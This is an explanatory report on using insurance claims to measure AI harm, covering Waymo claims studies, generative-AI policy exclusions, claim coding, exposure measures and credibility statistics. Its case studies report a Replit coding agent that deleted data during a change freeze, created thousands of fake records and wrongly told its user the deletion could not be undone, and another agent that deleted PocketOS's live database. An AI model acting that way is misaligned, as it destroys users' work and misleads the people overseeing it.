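Crash reports give a rough upper limit on how many claims could be missing from the insurance data because of private settlements. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* counts 648 reported Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles. At that rate, 25.3 million miles would produce about 141 crashes, many of them trivial. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in about 10% of the crashes they read. That makes about 15 crashes for which Waymo might be liable. Even if every one had led to a property damage claim, the reduction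 in such claims compared with human drivers would have been 81%.

Waymo also had a stake in the result. Its staff helped write both papers, and Swiss Re was its business partner. Waymo responds that Swiss Re supplied the benchmark and that claims handling followed the insurance industry's usual practice. This would make it hard for Waymo to bias the human side of the comparison, but outsiders can't inspect the claims files. They can check the crash comparison more easily because Waymo lists the federal report behind each crash.

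The IIHS study is the best independent check, although its mileage figures come from Waymo and two of its authors had earlier written guidelines for such studies with staff from Waymo and Swiss Re. Still, insurers fund IIHS and would lose money if they believed an exaggerated safety claim.

An updated claims study would be useful. If Waymo's claim rates and the benchmark had stayed the same, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 97 property damage claims and 21 bodily injury claims, and the interval for bodily injury would narrow from 72–99% to about 88–95%. Claims from later miles would also show whether the result holds for newer software and unfamiliar streets.

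### What insurers charge for automated miles

Some insurers have started to price automated driving separately. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% when a Tesla is using Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. Lemonade planned to start in Arizona and add Oregon in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). It uses Tesla's data to identify which miles the system drove. If the normal rate were 10 cents a mile and the system drove 600 of a customer's 1,000 miles, the charge for all 1,000 miles would fall from $100 to $70.

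The discount is not based on published insurance claims. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*, which advertises the policy, cites Tesla's own figures, including seven times fewer major collisions. According to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said the data showed that the system made driving about twice as safe, but he gave no details of what Tesla had provided.

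Taken at face value, Tesla's figure would mean about 86% fewer major collisions. Lemonade cut its price by much less, perhaps because it doubts the figure, or because premiums also cover theft, hail and administration. Swiss Re's results can't justify the discount because they concern a different company's cars, which have no driver.

Lemonade could eventually produce better evidence than Tesla has. It can compare claims from automated and manual miles driven by the same people in the same cars, which would remove many differences between customers. It would still have to adjust for road type and decide how to count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over. NHTSA's rule covers any crash in which the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. Without a similar rule, a crash could be counted as the driver's even if the system had handed over control in an emergency moments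 earlier.

Other insurers want more evidence before they charge different rates for automated miles. NAMIC, a US insurers' trade body, says they need credible loss data on claim frequency, severity, causes and repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Robotaxi fleets already need cover, though, and *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes insurers adapting their policies to them. Waymo has chosen the German insurer Allianz as its partner in Europe (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*).

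An insurer in a new city has almost no local claims data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* proposes combining local data with data from cities with similar roads and traffic. Actuaries call the weight they give to a city's own record its credibility, and the paper estimates weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for Waymo's four cities. If a city with a weight of 0.3 had 1 claim per million miles and the average elsewhere was 0.4, the city's estimated claim rate would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

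Software updates make the comparison harder because a new release can change the behaviour of a whole fleet at once, while a population of human drivers changes slowly. The paper therefore estimates separate effects for cities and software versions. This leaves few crashes in each group, even though the paper uses crash reports, which are far more numerous than claims.

### Why driving suits this method

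Human drivers do the same job as driverless cars on the same streets, and insurers have handled liability claims against them for decades. Swiss Re could therefore calculate how many claims to expect from human drivers without running an experiment. States generally require drivers to carry liability insurance, so the benchmark isn't limited to people who chose to buy it.

Miles are also easy to count, and they are roughly comparable between human drivers and robotaxis once the analyst has matched the roads. A crash usually leaves visible damage. The victim knows that it happened, can identify the car and can show an insurer a repair bill or medical record. Few other uses of AI have all of these advantages, and agreeing on a unit of use is particularly hard for chatbots and agents.

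Even with robotaxis, the method works only if the operator discloses its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts crashes that people would probably have reported to the police: 89 for Waymo, 50 for its former rival Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Some of these crashes happened with a human supervising. Cruise and Zoox did not publish the mileage needed to turn their counts into rates, so nobody outside the companies can tell whose cars crashed most often per mile.

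## Identifying AI in claims files

Waymo's claims are easy to find because the vehicle listed in the file shows that software was driving. Claims involving most other AI systems have no such identifier. Chatbots, agents and decision tools (such as software that ranks job applicants) cause losses that fall under ordinary business policies, and an insurer can settle a claim without recording that AI played a part. An analyst therefore has to work out which claims involve AI before counting them.

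### Where the losses land

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of harm. The table matches an AI-related loss to each of five common policies, using examples from Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* and from Gallagher, an insurance broker.

| Policy | AI-related loss | How the insurer would probably file it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A website's chatbot records customers without their consent | Privacy |
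| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | A doctor relies on an AI tool's wrong diagnosis | Malpractice |
| Commercial general liability | An AI-written search summary falsely names a company as a defendant in a lawsuit | Defamation |
| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Directors overstate what their company's AI can do | Misleading investors |
| Employment practices liability | A tool that screens job applications discriminates against women | Discrimination |

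It isn't always clear which policy should cover a claim. Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer, told Andrews that if an AI program injures someone, the claim might fall under general liability or cyber coverage. If an AI-driven warehouse robot started a fire, Gallagher's head of property insurance would expect property insurers to treat it as ordinary physical damage and pay.

Some AI losses may not fit any existing type of policy. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarizes a report by Gallagher's reinsurance arm, MIT and Testudo. According to the report, cyber policies typically don't pay when a chatbot's false answer costs someone money, and technology E&O policies protect companies that supply AI tools, not companies that use them. Testudo sells AI insurance and Gallagher arranges it, so both benefit if businesses believe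 their existing policies have gaps.

### Silent coverage

A policy provides silent AI coverage if it doesn't mention AI but would still pay for some losses that AI causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent coverage accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Trout's employer sells AI underwriting, and the figure is hard to check because insurers don't measure exposure they haven't identified. But most policies predate AI agents, so silent coverage plausibly accounts for most of the exposure.

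Insurers rarely label claims under these policies as AI claims because the label doesn't affect the payment. An adjuster has to establish whether the policy covers that kind of loss and how much the insurer owes. If a consultant's report contains a costly error, the insurer pays the same amount under a silent policy whether the consultant or a chatbot wrote the faulty paragraph. An adviser quoted by Andrews says that many insurers are quietly treating AI incidents as extensions of cyber, fraud and professional liability risk. Gallagher's Paige Cheasley adds that AI is often only part of a larger problem that led to the claim.

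A claims file that mentions AI may not describe harm that AI caused. Coalition, a cyber insurer, analysed nearly 200 claims from 2023–25 and found chatbots in 5% of the web privacy claims, which is ten claims at most. The plaintiffs sued under a 1969 Florida law, alleging that the chat had recorded them without their consent. The chatbots hadn't malfunctioned, and a chat window staffed by a human could have led to the same lawsuits.

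### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which wrote the standard car policy described earlier, also drafts forms for general liability insurance. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI, which insurers can choose to add to their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

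- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI to include any machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The word "responses" could make this definition very broad. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, imagines a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective parts, causing thousands of identical claims. Most engineers wouldn't call that system generative, but an insurer might argue that "pass" is a response.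 A chatbot that follows a fixed script would fall outside the definition because it isn't trained on data.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use ISO's forms or their own versions. Although the title refers to policies, the figure comes from a review of filings with state regulators. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. An analyst would need the number of policies with each wording to calculate a claim frequency.

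Some insurers have gone further. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and E&O policies that isn't limited to generative AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Insurance Journal reports that it applies even if the policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Hamilton has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a similar exclusion that applies only to AI use "by the insured". ISO's wording has no such limit, so an insurer might also invoke it when a supplier's AI caused the harm.

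*Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, reports sweeping AI exclusions in directors and officers, errors and omissions, employment practices and crime policies. It says cyber insurers have so far mostly continued to cover AI losses. If this continues, AI losses will remain in cyber claims data but disappear from much of the rest, making AI harm look more like a cybersecurity problem than it is.

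### Disputes over "arising out of"

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to draft a machine's maintenance schedule and doesn't notice that the draft omits a safety check, and the machine later injures a visitor. The engineer should have caught the mistake, but the injury may still "arise out of" generative AI. The law firm Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that AI may not have to be the only cause of a loss. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* also says ISO's exclusion may apply when AI is just one contributing factor.

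Courts haven't yet settled how close the connection must be. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that there was no leading case on AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer it interviewed, expects the first disputes to arise under E&O and D&O policies. Courts may also have to decide whether harm from AI is an "occurrence" (roughly, an accident), which general liability policies require. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists this among the open questions.

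A ruling on social media shows how much this second question could matter. In February 2026 a Delaware court held that a group of insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits alleging that it designed its platforms to addict children (Malone and O'Neill, 2026, *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the court reasoned that the resulting harm was not an accident because Meta had intended its design choices. If the ruling stands, those insurers may pay nothing for these lawsuits, whether or not the platforms harmed anyone. An insurer could try the same argument for a chatbot designed to keep people talking.

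### How wording changes the count

Policy wording also determines who benefits from finding that AI was involved in a claim. Nobody benefits under a silent policy. If the policy excludes AI losses, the insurer benefits because it can refuse to pay, and the policyholder has a reason not to mention AI. If the policy has affirmative AI coverage, which expressly covers stated AI losses, the policyholder has a reason to mention it.

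Suppose a group of businesses has 20 AI-related losses a year and claims for all of them. Their policies don't mention AI, so the insurers pay all 20 claims and note AI's role in two. The insurers then add an AI exclusion to half of the policies. They find AI in nine of the ten losses under those policies and refuse to pay those nine. They note AI in one of the ten losses under the unchanged policies.

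| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related losses | 20 | 20 |
| Claims labelled as AI claims | 2 | 10 |
| AI-related losses that insurers paid | 20 | 11 |
| Paid claims labelled as AI claims | 2 | 1 |

One analyst could report that AI claims had risen fivefold and another that they had halved, even though the harm hadn't changed. To avoid this, a study should keep refused claims in the data and record each policy's wording. Even that won't help if businesses know about the exclusion and stop claiming.

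### Coding a claim

The AI label should therefore depend on what happened, not on whether the insurer paid. An analyst can ask five questions about each claim and should accept "unknown" as an answer to any of them.

1. Was an AI system involved, and whose was it? Criminals used deepfake videos of an employee's colleagues to steal millions from the firm Arup. That is an AI-related loss, but Arup's own AI didn't cause it, so it needs a separate code.
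2. What did the system do? It may have given information, made or recommended a decision, or taken an action such as sending money or deleting a file.
3. Would the loss have happened without it? The comparison should be with how the business would otherwise have done the job. For the Florida chatbot lawsuits, the alternative might be a live chat with staff, and the answer is probably yes.
4. Who controlled it? One company may have trained the model, another built the product and a third decided what the product could access.
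5. Which model and version was running? A supplier can update a model at any time, so claims from before and after an update may concern quite different systems.

The third question is the hardest because it concerns something that didn't happen. Adjusters will often know only that AI contributed, so that is worth recording separately. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a loss as AI-mediated if the AI's behaviour was a substantial cause, even if human error made the loss worse. An insurer relying on an "arising out of" exclusion might accept a weaker connection, which is another reason not to base the label on the coverage decision.

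Small error rates can make the count badly wrong when AI claims are rare. Suppose 100 claims in 10,000 involve AI. A coder who finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 will report 288 AI claims, 198 of them wrongly. Trout and colleagues point out that language models are very good at turning free text into structured data, which would make it affordable to read every file. But the model in Jang's study of crash reports often misidentified which vehicle had hit the other, so people should check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims.

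Two people should also code the same sample independently. If each finds AI in 10% of files, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so 90% agreement would not be very impressive.

### Records and logs

Trout and colleagues propose these fields for a shared record of AI incidents.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | A short description in plain text |
| System type | Forms of input and output, underlying model, product version |
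| Deployment | Before or after release, internal or external |
| Harm type | Bodily injury, property damage, purely financial loss, privacy, reputation, discrimination, intellectual property, environmental, regulatory fine, criminal |
| Estimated losses | The cost of the incident |
| Entities | Who was involved and who suffered the effects |
| Root causes | Any that investigators have identified |
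| Forensic data | Model documentation, logs of the tools an agent used, redacted transcripts, reasoning traces |
| Metadata | Dates, location, sources, incident number |

This list has no field for whether the loss would have happened without AI. A claims study would also need the policy's wording on AI, the insurer's decision and the reason for it.

The reason for a refusal matters because an insurer may refuse an AI-related claim on grounds unrelated to AI. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder. Leung and colleagues note that cyber policies commonly require isolated backups, but PocketOS's hosting provider kept the backups with the live data. An insurer could have refused a claim on that basis alone, and might then have recorded a backup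 failure in the file with no mention of AI.

Answering the five questions also requires the right logs. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping an unalterable record of each run, with the model's name, provider and version, its settings and safety filters, the prompt, any documents the model retrieved, the tools it used, its output and what happened next. For an agent, the log should also show whose credentials it used and which actions a human approved. They think a copy of the model is usually unnecessary.

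The business using the AI often holds only part of this information. It can usually log prompts, outputs and tool use, but the supplier controls the details of the model and its safety filters and may not have to share them unless the contract requires it. Companies that use AI features inside ordinary office software may have only the logs the vendor lets them export. Privacy law also limits record-keeping because prompts can contain personal data. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only what an investigator would need, and only for as long as someone could still file a claim.

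Differences in logging can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each have ten AI-related losses. The one with thorough logs can trace nine of them to AI, and the one with poor logs can trace two. The company with thorough logs would then appear to have more than four times as many AI losses.

### The CER framework

Leung and colleagues have also proposed CER, a way to judge whether a company could recover an AI-related loss from an insurer. It is named after its three scores, which each run from 0 to 3.

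- **Control boundary:** Did technical limits keep the system within what the company allowed? An instruction in a prompt doesn't count by itself, because an agent can ignore it.
- **Evidence reconstruction:** Can an outsider establish from the records what state the system was in, what inputs it had, which controls applied, what it did and how that caused the loss?
- **Insurance response:** Does the company have a policy that would cover the loss?

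A loss counts as "transfer-aligned", meaning that the risk has probably moved to an insurer, if all three scores are at least 2. A company with excellent controls and explicit AI cover but few logs might score 3, 1 and 3, and would fail because it couldn't prove its claim.

The evidence questions are useful for anyone coding claims, but the insurance score doesn't measure harm. Two identical losses can get different scores because one company bought better cover. The framework is also unproven on real claims. Leung and colleagues illustrate it with public accounts of three incidents, and acknowledge that they haven't tested it on a large set of claims or measured whether different people would give the same scores. They also warn that if insurers start to reward high scores, companies may keep only the records that make them look good.

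### Air Canada and Replit

Two of those incidents test the coding questions well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the discount after booking, but the airline's policy required them to apply beforehand. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline liable. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

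In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion.

| Question | Air Canada's chatbot | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | A chatbot, but of unknown type | Yes |
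| What did it do? | Gave false information | Deleted and fabricated data |
| Would the loss have happened without it? | Probably not if the customer had read the policy; unknown if they had phoned the airline | Probably not |
| Who controlled it? | Air Canada; any supplier's role is unknown | Replit supplied the agent; Lemkin gave it instructions |
| Which model and version? | Unknown | Unknown |
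| How large was the loss? | C$812.02, excluding the airline's own legal costs | Unknown |
| Did anyone make an insurance claim? | Unknown | Unknown |
| CER scores | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |

Trout and colleagues say the Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. They may be right, but Leung and colleagues found no sign in the public decision that the airline had produced records of the prompt, the model or the text it drew on. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model made up the rule or the chatbot repeated a person's written mistake. ISO's exclusion might apply in the first case but not the second. The sum was also tiny for an airline and could easily have been below its deductible, in which case insurance would have paid nothing for one of the best-known AI failures.

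Accounts of the Replit incident differ in whether they attribute a motive to the agent. Trout and colleagues say that it faked the records to cover up the deletion, while Leung and colleagues say only that the fabrication appears to have masked it. Logs could establish the order of events but might not explain why the agent acted as it did. A coder should record the deletion and the fake data and leave the motive blank.

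The Replit incident could also have produced two claims. Lemkin might have made a first-party claim for lost data and also sought compensation from Replit, which could have claimed on its own liability policy. As with Ruth and Omar's crash, an analyst would need to link the two files to avoid counting the incident twice.

### What surveys and lawsuits can tell us

In Gallagher's 2026 survey, a fifth of respondents from the insurance industry said that their insureds had suffered losses or made claims because of AI-related risks. Among respondents who reported losses, just over half said that insurance had covered the losses in full, 44% said in part and 3% said not at all. This suggests that existing policies often pay for AI losses. But insurance professionals are less likely to hear about losses that no policy covers, so the true uninsured share is probably higher than 3%.

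The survey result can't be turned into a claim frequency because it counts respondents, not policies. If each respondent deals with 20 policyholders, about 1.1% of policyholders would need to have had an AI-related loss for a fifth of respondents to know of at least one (1 − 0.8^(1/20)). If each deals with 500, the figure is about 0.04%, roughly 25 times lower. The question also combines claims with losses that never became claims, and respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as an AI-related risk.

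Lawsuits are easier to count. According to Risk & Insurance, the report by Gallagher's reinsurance arm, MIT and Testudo found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with growth of 59% in 2023–24 and 137% in 2024–25. Gallagher also cites a figure of over 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning. The two totals aren't comparable, since the first is cumulative and limited to generative AI, while the second covers only open cases but includes older kinds of AI.

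A lawsuit is an allegation and may never lead to an insurance payment. It can represent one person or, in a class action, millions. Trout and colleagues point out that many disputes settle before anyone sues. Patent and copyright cases made up 23% of the lawsuits in the report, and they mostly concern how companies built their AI systems rather than accidents the systems caused.

Lawsuit counts, like the AI Incident Database, don't measure exposure. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If lawsuits grew by 137% over the same period, lawsuits per dollar spent fell by at least 41%. Lawsuits can therefore rise steeply while the rate of harm falls. These figures don't show that AI became safer, however, because lawsuits often follow the harm by months or years and spending is only a rough measure of AI use.

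## Choosing a measure of AI use and gathering enough claims

The number of AI claims, like the number of lawsuits, can rise while the rate of harm falls, so an analyst needs to divide claims by exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations with such a response fell from 60% to 33%.

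That fall depends on data from OpenAI itself. Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count of bad responses, so they multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly, and assumed other companies' chatbots were similar. A raw count of such harms would have been a worse measure, though. Their count from the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two entries each described a large group of people or chatbots.

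### What makes a good unit

The exposure base is the unit in which insurers count exposure. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, explains that it only approximates the true exposure, which changes all the time. A car is in much more danger on a crowded street with a drunk driver than in a locked garage, but the insurer charges for a month of cover either way. A good unit rises in proportion to expected losses, is easy to determine, and is hard for customers or underwriters to manipulate. To track AI harm over several years, an analyst also needs a unit that keeps its meaning when prices fall or models become more efficient.

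| Measure | Does it track the chance of harm? | Can an outsider audit it? | Does it survive changes in price or efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy years | Poorly, since a small trial counts as much as a company-wide system | Yes, from the insurer's files | Yes, but it misses growth in use |
| Users | Partly, but it ignores how much each person does | Only with the provider's records | Mostly |
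| Messages | Fairly well for chatbots, poorly for agents that work for hours on one instruction | Yes, from logs | Mostly, though better models may need fewer messages |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | Poorly | Yes, from bills | No |
| Spending | Partly | Yes, from invoices | No |
| Completed tasks | Well, if the tasks are alike | Yes, if everyone agrees what counts as a task | Mostly, unless the tasks get harder |
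| Value of transactions | Well for the size of financial losses, poorly for other harms | Yes, from accounts | Yes, apart from general inflation |

The choice of measure can easily determine whether the claim rate rises or falls. Suppose 100 businesses make 50 AI claims one year and 60 the next. Their chatbots hold 50% more conversations and use 4.5 times as many tokens in the second year, but the businesses spend 25% less on them because prices have dropped. Claims have risen by 20% per policy year and 60% per dollar spent, but fallen by 20% per conversation and 73% per token.

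Tokens are probably the worst of these measures. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for slightly better results. Spending can also misstate risk, as insurers know from other businesses. Bouska compares a shop selling expensive imported shoes with a mass-market shop that has the same receipts. The expensive shop has far fewer customers who could trip and sue.

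Policy years are always available, but they don't reflect large changes in how much a business uses AI. Trout and colleagues report, from anecdotal evidence, that a company's AI use typically jumps when it moves from a trial to full production, so they want premiums to depend on usage.

Tasks seem the best unit for agents. The count should include every task the agent started, because an agent that deletes a database halfway through may never complete its task. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed unit that links a customer, a task, the log of the agent's actions and the assets at risk. The assets matter because the same action may be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a bank's live systems. Xu and colleagues also think insurers can compare tasks only within a defined role, with a fixed type of work and limited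 permissions.

In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one price per product to $569 with prices based on all this information. But they used their own rules to generate the simulated losses from the same information, so a small error was to be expected. They acknowledge that records of settled claims for AI agents don't exist yet, and that their results aren't final insurance rates.

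Criminal use of AI has no good exposure measure, because criminals don't report failed attempts. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. That measures interest in the software, which may have little to do with the number of attempted frauds.

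An insurer starting now should record policy years and at least one measure of use, such as conversations for chatbots or tasks for agents. Bouska warns that changing the unit later is expensive because the insurer must either collect both kinds of data for at least a year or contact every customer.

### The incident-to-usage ratio

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, using public incidents and company disclosures rather than insurance claims. The analysis comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which benefits if insurers decide that AI is insurable.

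They combined four series into an index of incidents and five into an index of usage.

| Index | Series | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database | Depends on press coverage, which may decline as failures become routine |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures: notices under an EU law on online content, its own moderation actions, and reports to a US child-protection centre | Better detection raises the count; no 2023 figures for the EU data |
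| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts and reports to the same centre | No 2023 figures for bans; part of 2024 is an estimate |
| Incidents | 173 lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI | Allegations, mostly from the US |
| Usage | Monthly users of Google's Gemini | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| Usage | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Ignores how much each person uses it |
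| Usage | Daily messages to ChatGPT | No 2023 figure |
| Usage | Tokens processed by all providers | Inflated by reasoning models and by AI in Google searches |
| Usage | Business spending on access to AI models, with double weight | Not adjusted for falling prices; misses companies' in-house models |

Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had the data, then averaged the series in each index. By 2025, the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell from 1 to 0.196 (3.77 ÷ 19.26), a drop of about 80% in two years.

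They then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and without each possible pair, whether from the same index or different ones. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With one series missing, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level. The ratio rose sharply in the version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. Only the two companies' disclosures remained, and they contain very little 2023 data.

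This is less reassuring than 44 separate confirmations would be, because the versions share most of their data. The averaging is also hard to follow. Four series with an average of 3.77 add up to 15.08, so removing one could raise the average to 5.03 at most, but Trout and colleagues report an average of 5.94 without the AI Incident Database. They presumably rescaled the series that had no 2023 figure, but they don't explain how.

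The next table shows how much the result depends on the choice of numerator and denominator. The Gemini row follows from their published index values. The row for weekly ChatGPT users is a rough calculation from Mengesha and colleagues' figures of 140 million users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.

| Incidents | Usage | Fall in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | Full index | 80% |
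| Index without the AI Incident Database | Full index | 69% |
| Full index | Index without Gemini users | 75% |
| Full index | Index without ChatGPT users | 89% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on AI models | 91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on AI models | 88% |
| AI Incident Database | Weekly ChatGPT users | About 64% |
| OpenAI's disclosures | ChatGPT messages, 2024–25 only | 12% |

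The last row is the only one that compares incidents and usage at the same company, and it shows by far the smallest fall. It covers one year instead of two, but even per year the full ratio fell faster, by an average of 56%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some improvement.

Under-reporting could have the opposite effect. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. The full ratio could have stayed level only if the share of incidents captured by the incident index fell by about four-fifths between 2023 and 2025. That would be a very large drop, but nobody has measured how much the share changed. The ratio can also fall because people start using AI for trivial tasks, even if AI is no safer for important ones.

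Trout and colleagues conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents. They point out that three annual figures can't establish a statistically significant trend, and that the incident index includes misuse that companies prevented and unproven allegations as well as actual harm. The index mostly reflects consumer use, while their main concern is business agents, whose failures companies have reasons to hide. The ratio also doesn't measure how bad the incidents are, and they think the worst ones are becoming more costly.

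### How many claims are enough?

Claims data could avoid some of these problems, but only if there are enough claims. Actuaries have a traditional threshold of 1,082, above which they give full weight to a group's own record. The approach goes back to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on insurance for workplace injuries, according to *Limited fluctuation credibility theory*. The figure comes from requiring the number of claims to be within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time:

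1. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, the standard deviation is √m.
2. For a large m, the count falls within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean 90% of the time.
3. The requirement is therefore 1.645√m ≤ 0.05m, which gives m ≥ (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082.

The 5% and 90% are matters of judgement. An actuary who accepted an error of 10% would need only 271 claims.

According to *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency*, 1,082 is acceptable for claim frequency if the insured risks are similar and independent and their claims follow a Poisson distribution. It isn't enough for overall loss, because payments vary too. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers, in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium*, noted that almost all earlier work on the subject had ignored claim amounts. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the correction:

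claims needed = 1,082 × [variance of count ÷ mean of count + (standard deviation of payment ÷ mean payment)²]

If the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution and the standard deviation of payments is three times the mean, the requirement is 1,082 × (1 + 9) = 10,820 claims. AI losses range from the cost of a chatbot's mistake about a refund to lost contracts worth millions, so the number required could well be higher.

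A new AI system may have no claims at all. In that case the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the claim rate: with 95% confidence, it is below 3 divided by the exposure. The reason is that if the expected number of claims were 3, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Call one AI system in use at one business for a year a deployment year. After 1,000 deployment years without a claim, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000. (The intervals given earlier for Waymo allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.)

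### Making use of a few claims

An insurer can't wait for 1,082 claims before it sets a price. It can instead combine a system's own record with the average for similar systems, as in the earlier example of a robotaxi company entering a new city. A common formula for the weight on the system's own record is:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the system's exposure, and k is the variance of results within a system divided by the variance of true rates between systems. If systems differ a lot, k is small and each system's own record gets more weight.

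Suppose customer service agents average 1 claim per 1,000 deployment years, and their true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000. For one deployment year, the variance within a system is about 0.001 and the variance between systems is 0.0005², so their ratio, k, is about 4,000. One agent has had 4 claims in 2,000 deployment years, or 2 per 1,000. Its own rate gets a weight of 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 4,000), or a third, so its estimated rate is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 ≈ 1.33 per 1,000.

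This estimate is a sensible basis for a price, but it doesn't show that the agent is worse than average. An average agent would have 4 or more claims in 2,000 deployment years about 14% of the time. The estimate also depends on k, which an insurer would have to guess until it had claims from many systems.

### Comparing two groups

Comparing two groups requires a different calculation. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion, reduces claims by 20%. The groups with and without the safeguard have equal exposure, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real.

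If the comparison group has C claims, the group with the safeguard should have 0.8C. The standard error formula used earlier gives √(1/C + 1/(0.8C)) = √(2.25/C). For an 80% chance of success, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 for statistical significance and 0.84 for the 80%. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, so:

C = 2.25 × (2.8 ÷ 0.223)² ≈ 350

The insurer needs about 350 claims in the comparison group and 280 in the other. The table repeats the calculation for other effects, with an invented rate of one claim per 1,000 deployment years in the comparison group.

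| Reduction in claims | Claims in comparison group | Claims in group with safeguard | Deployment years in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 | 1,490,000 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 | 350,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50,000 |

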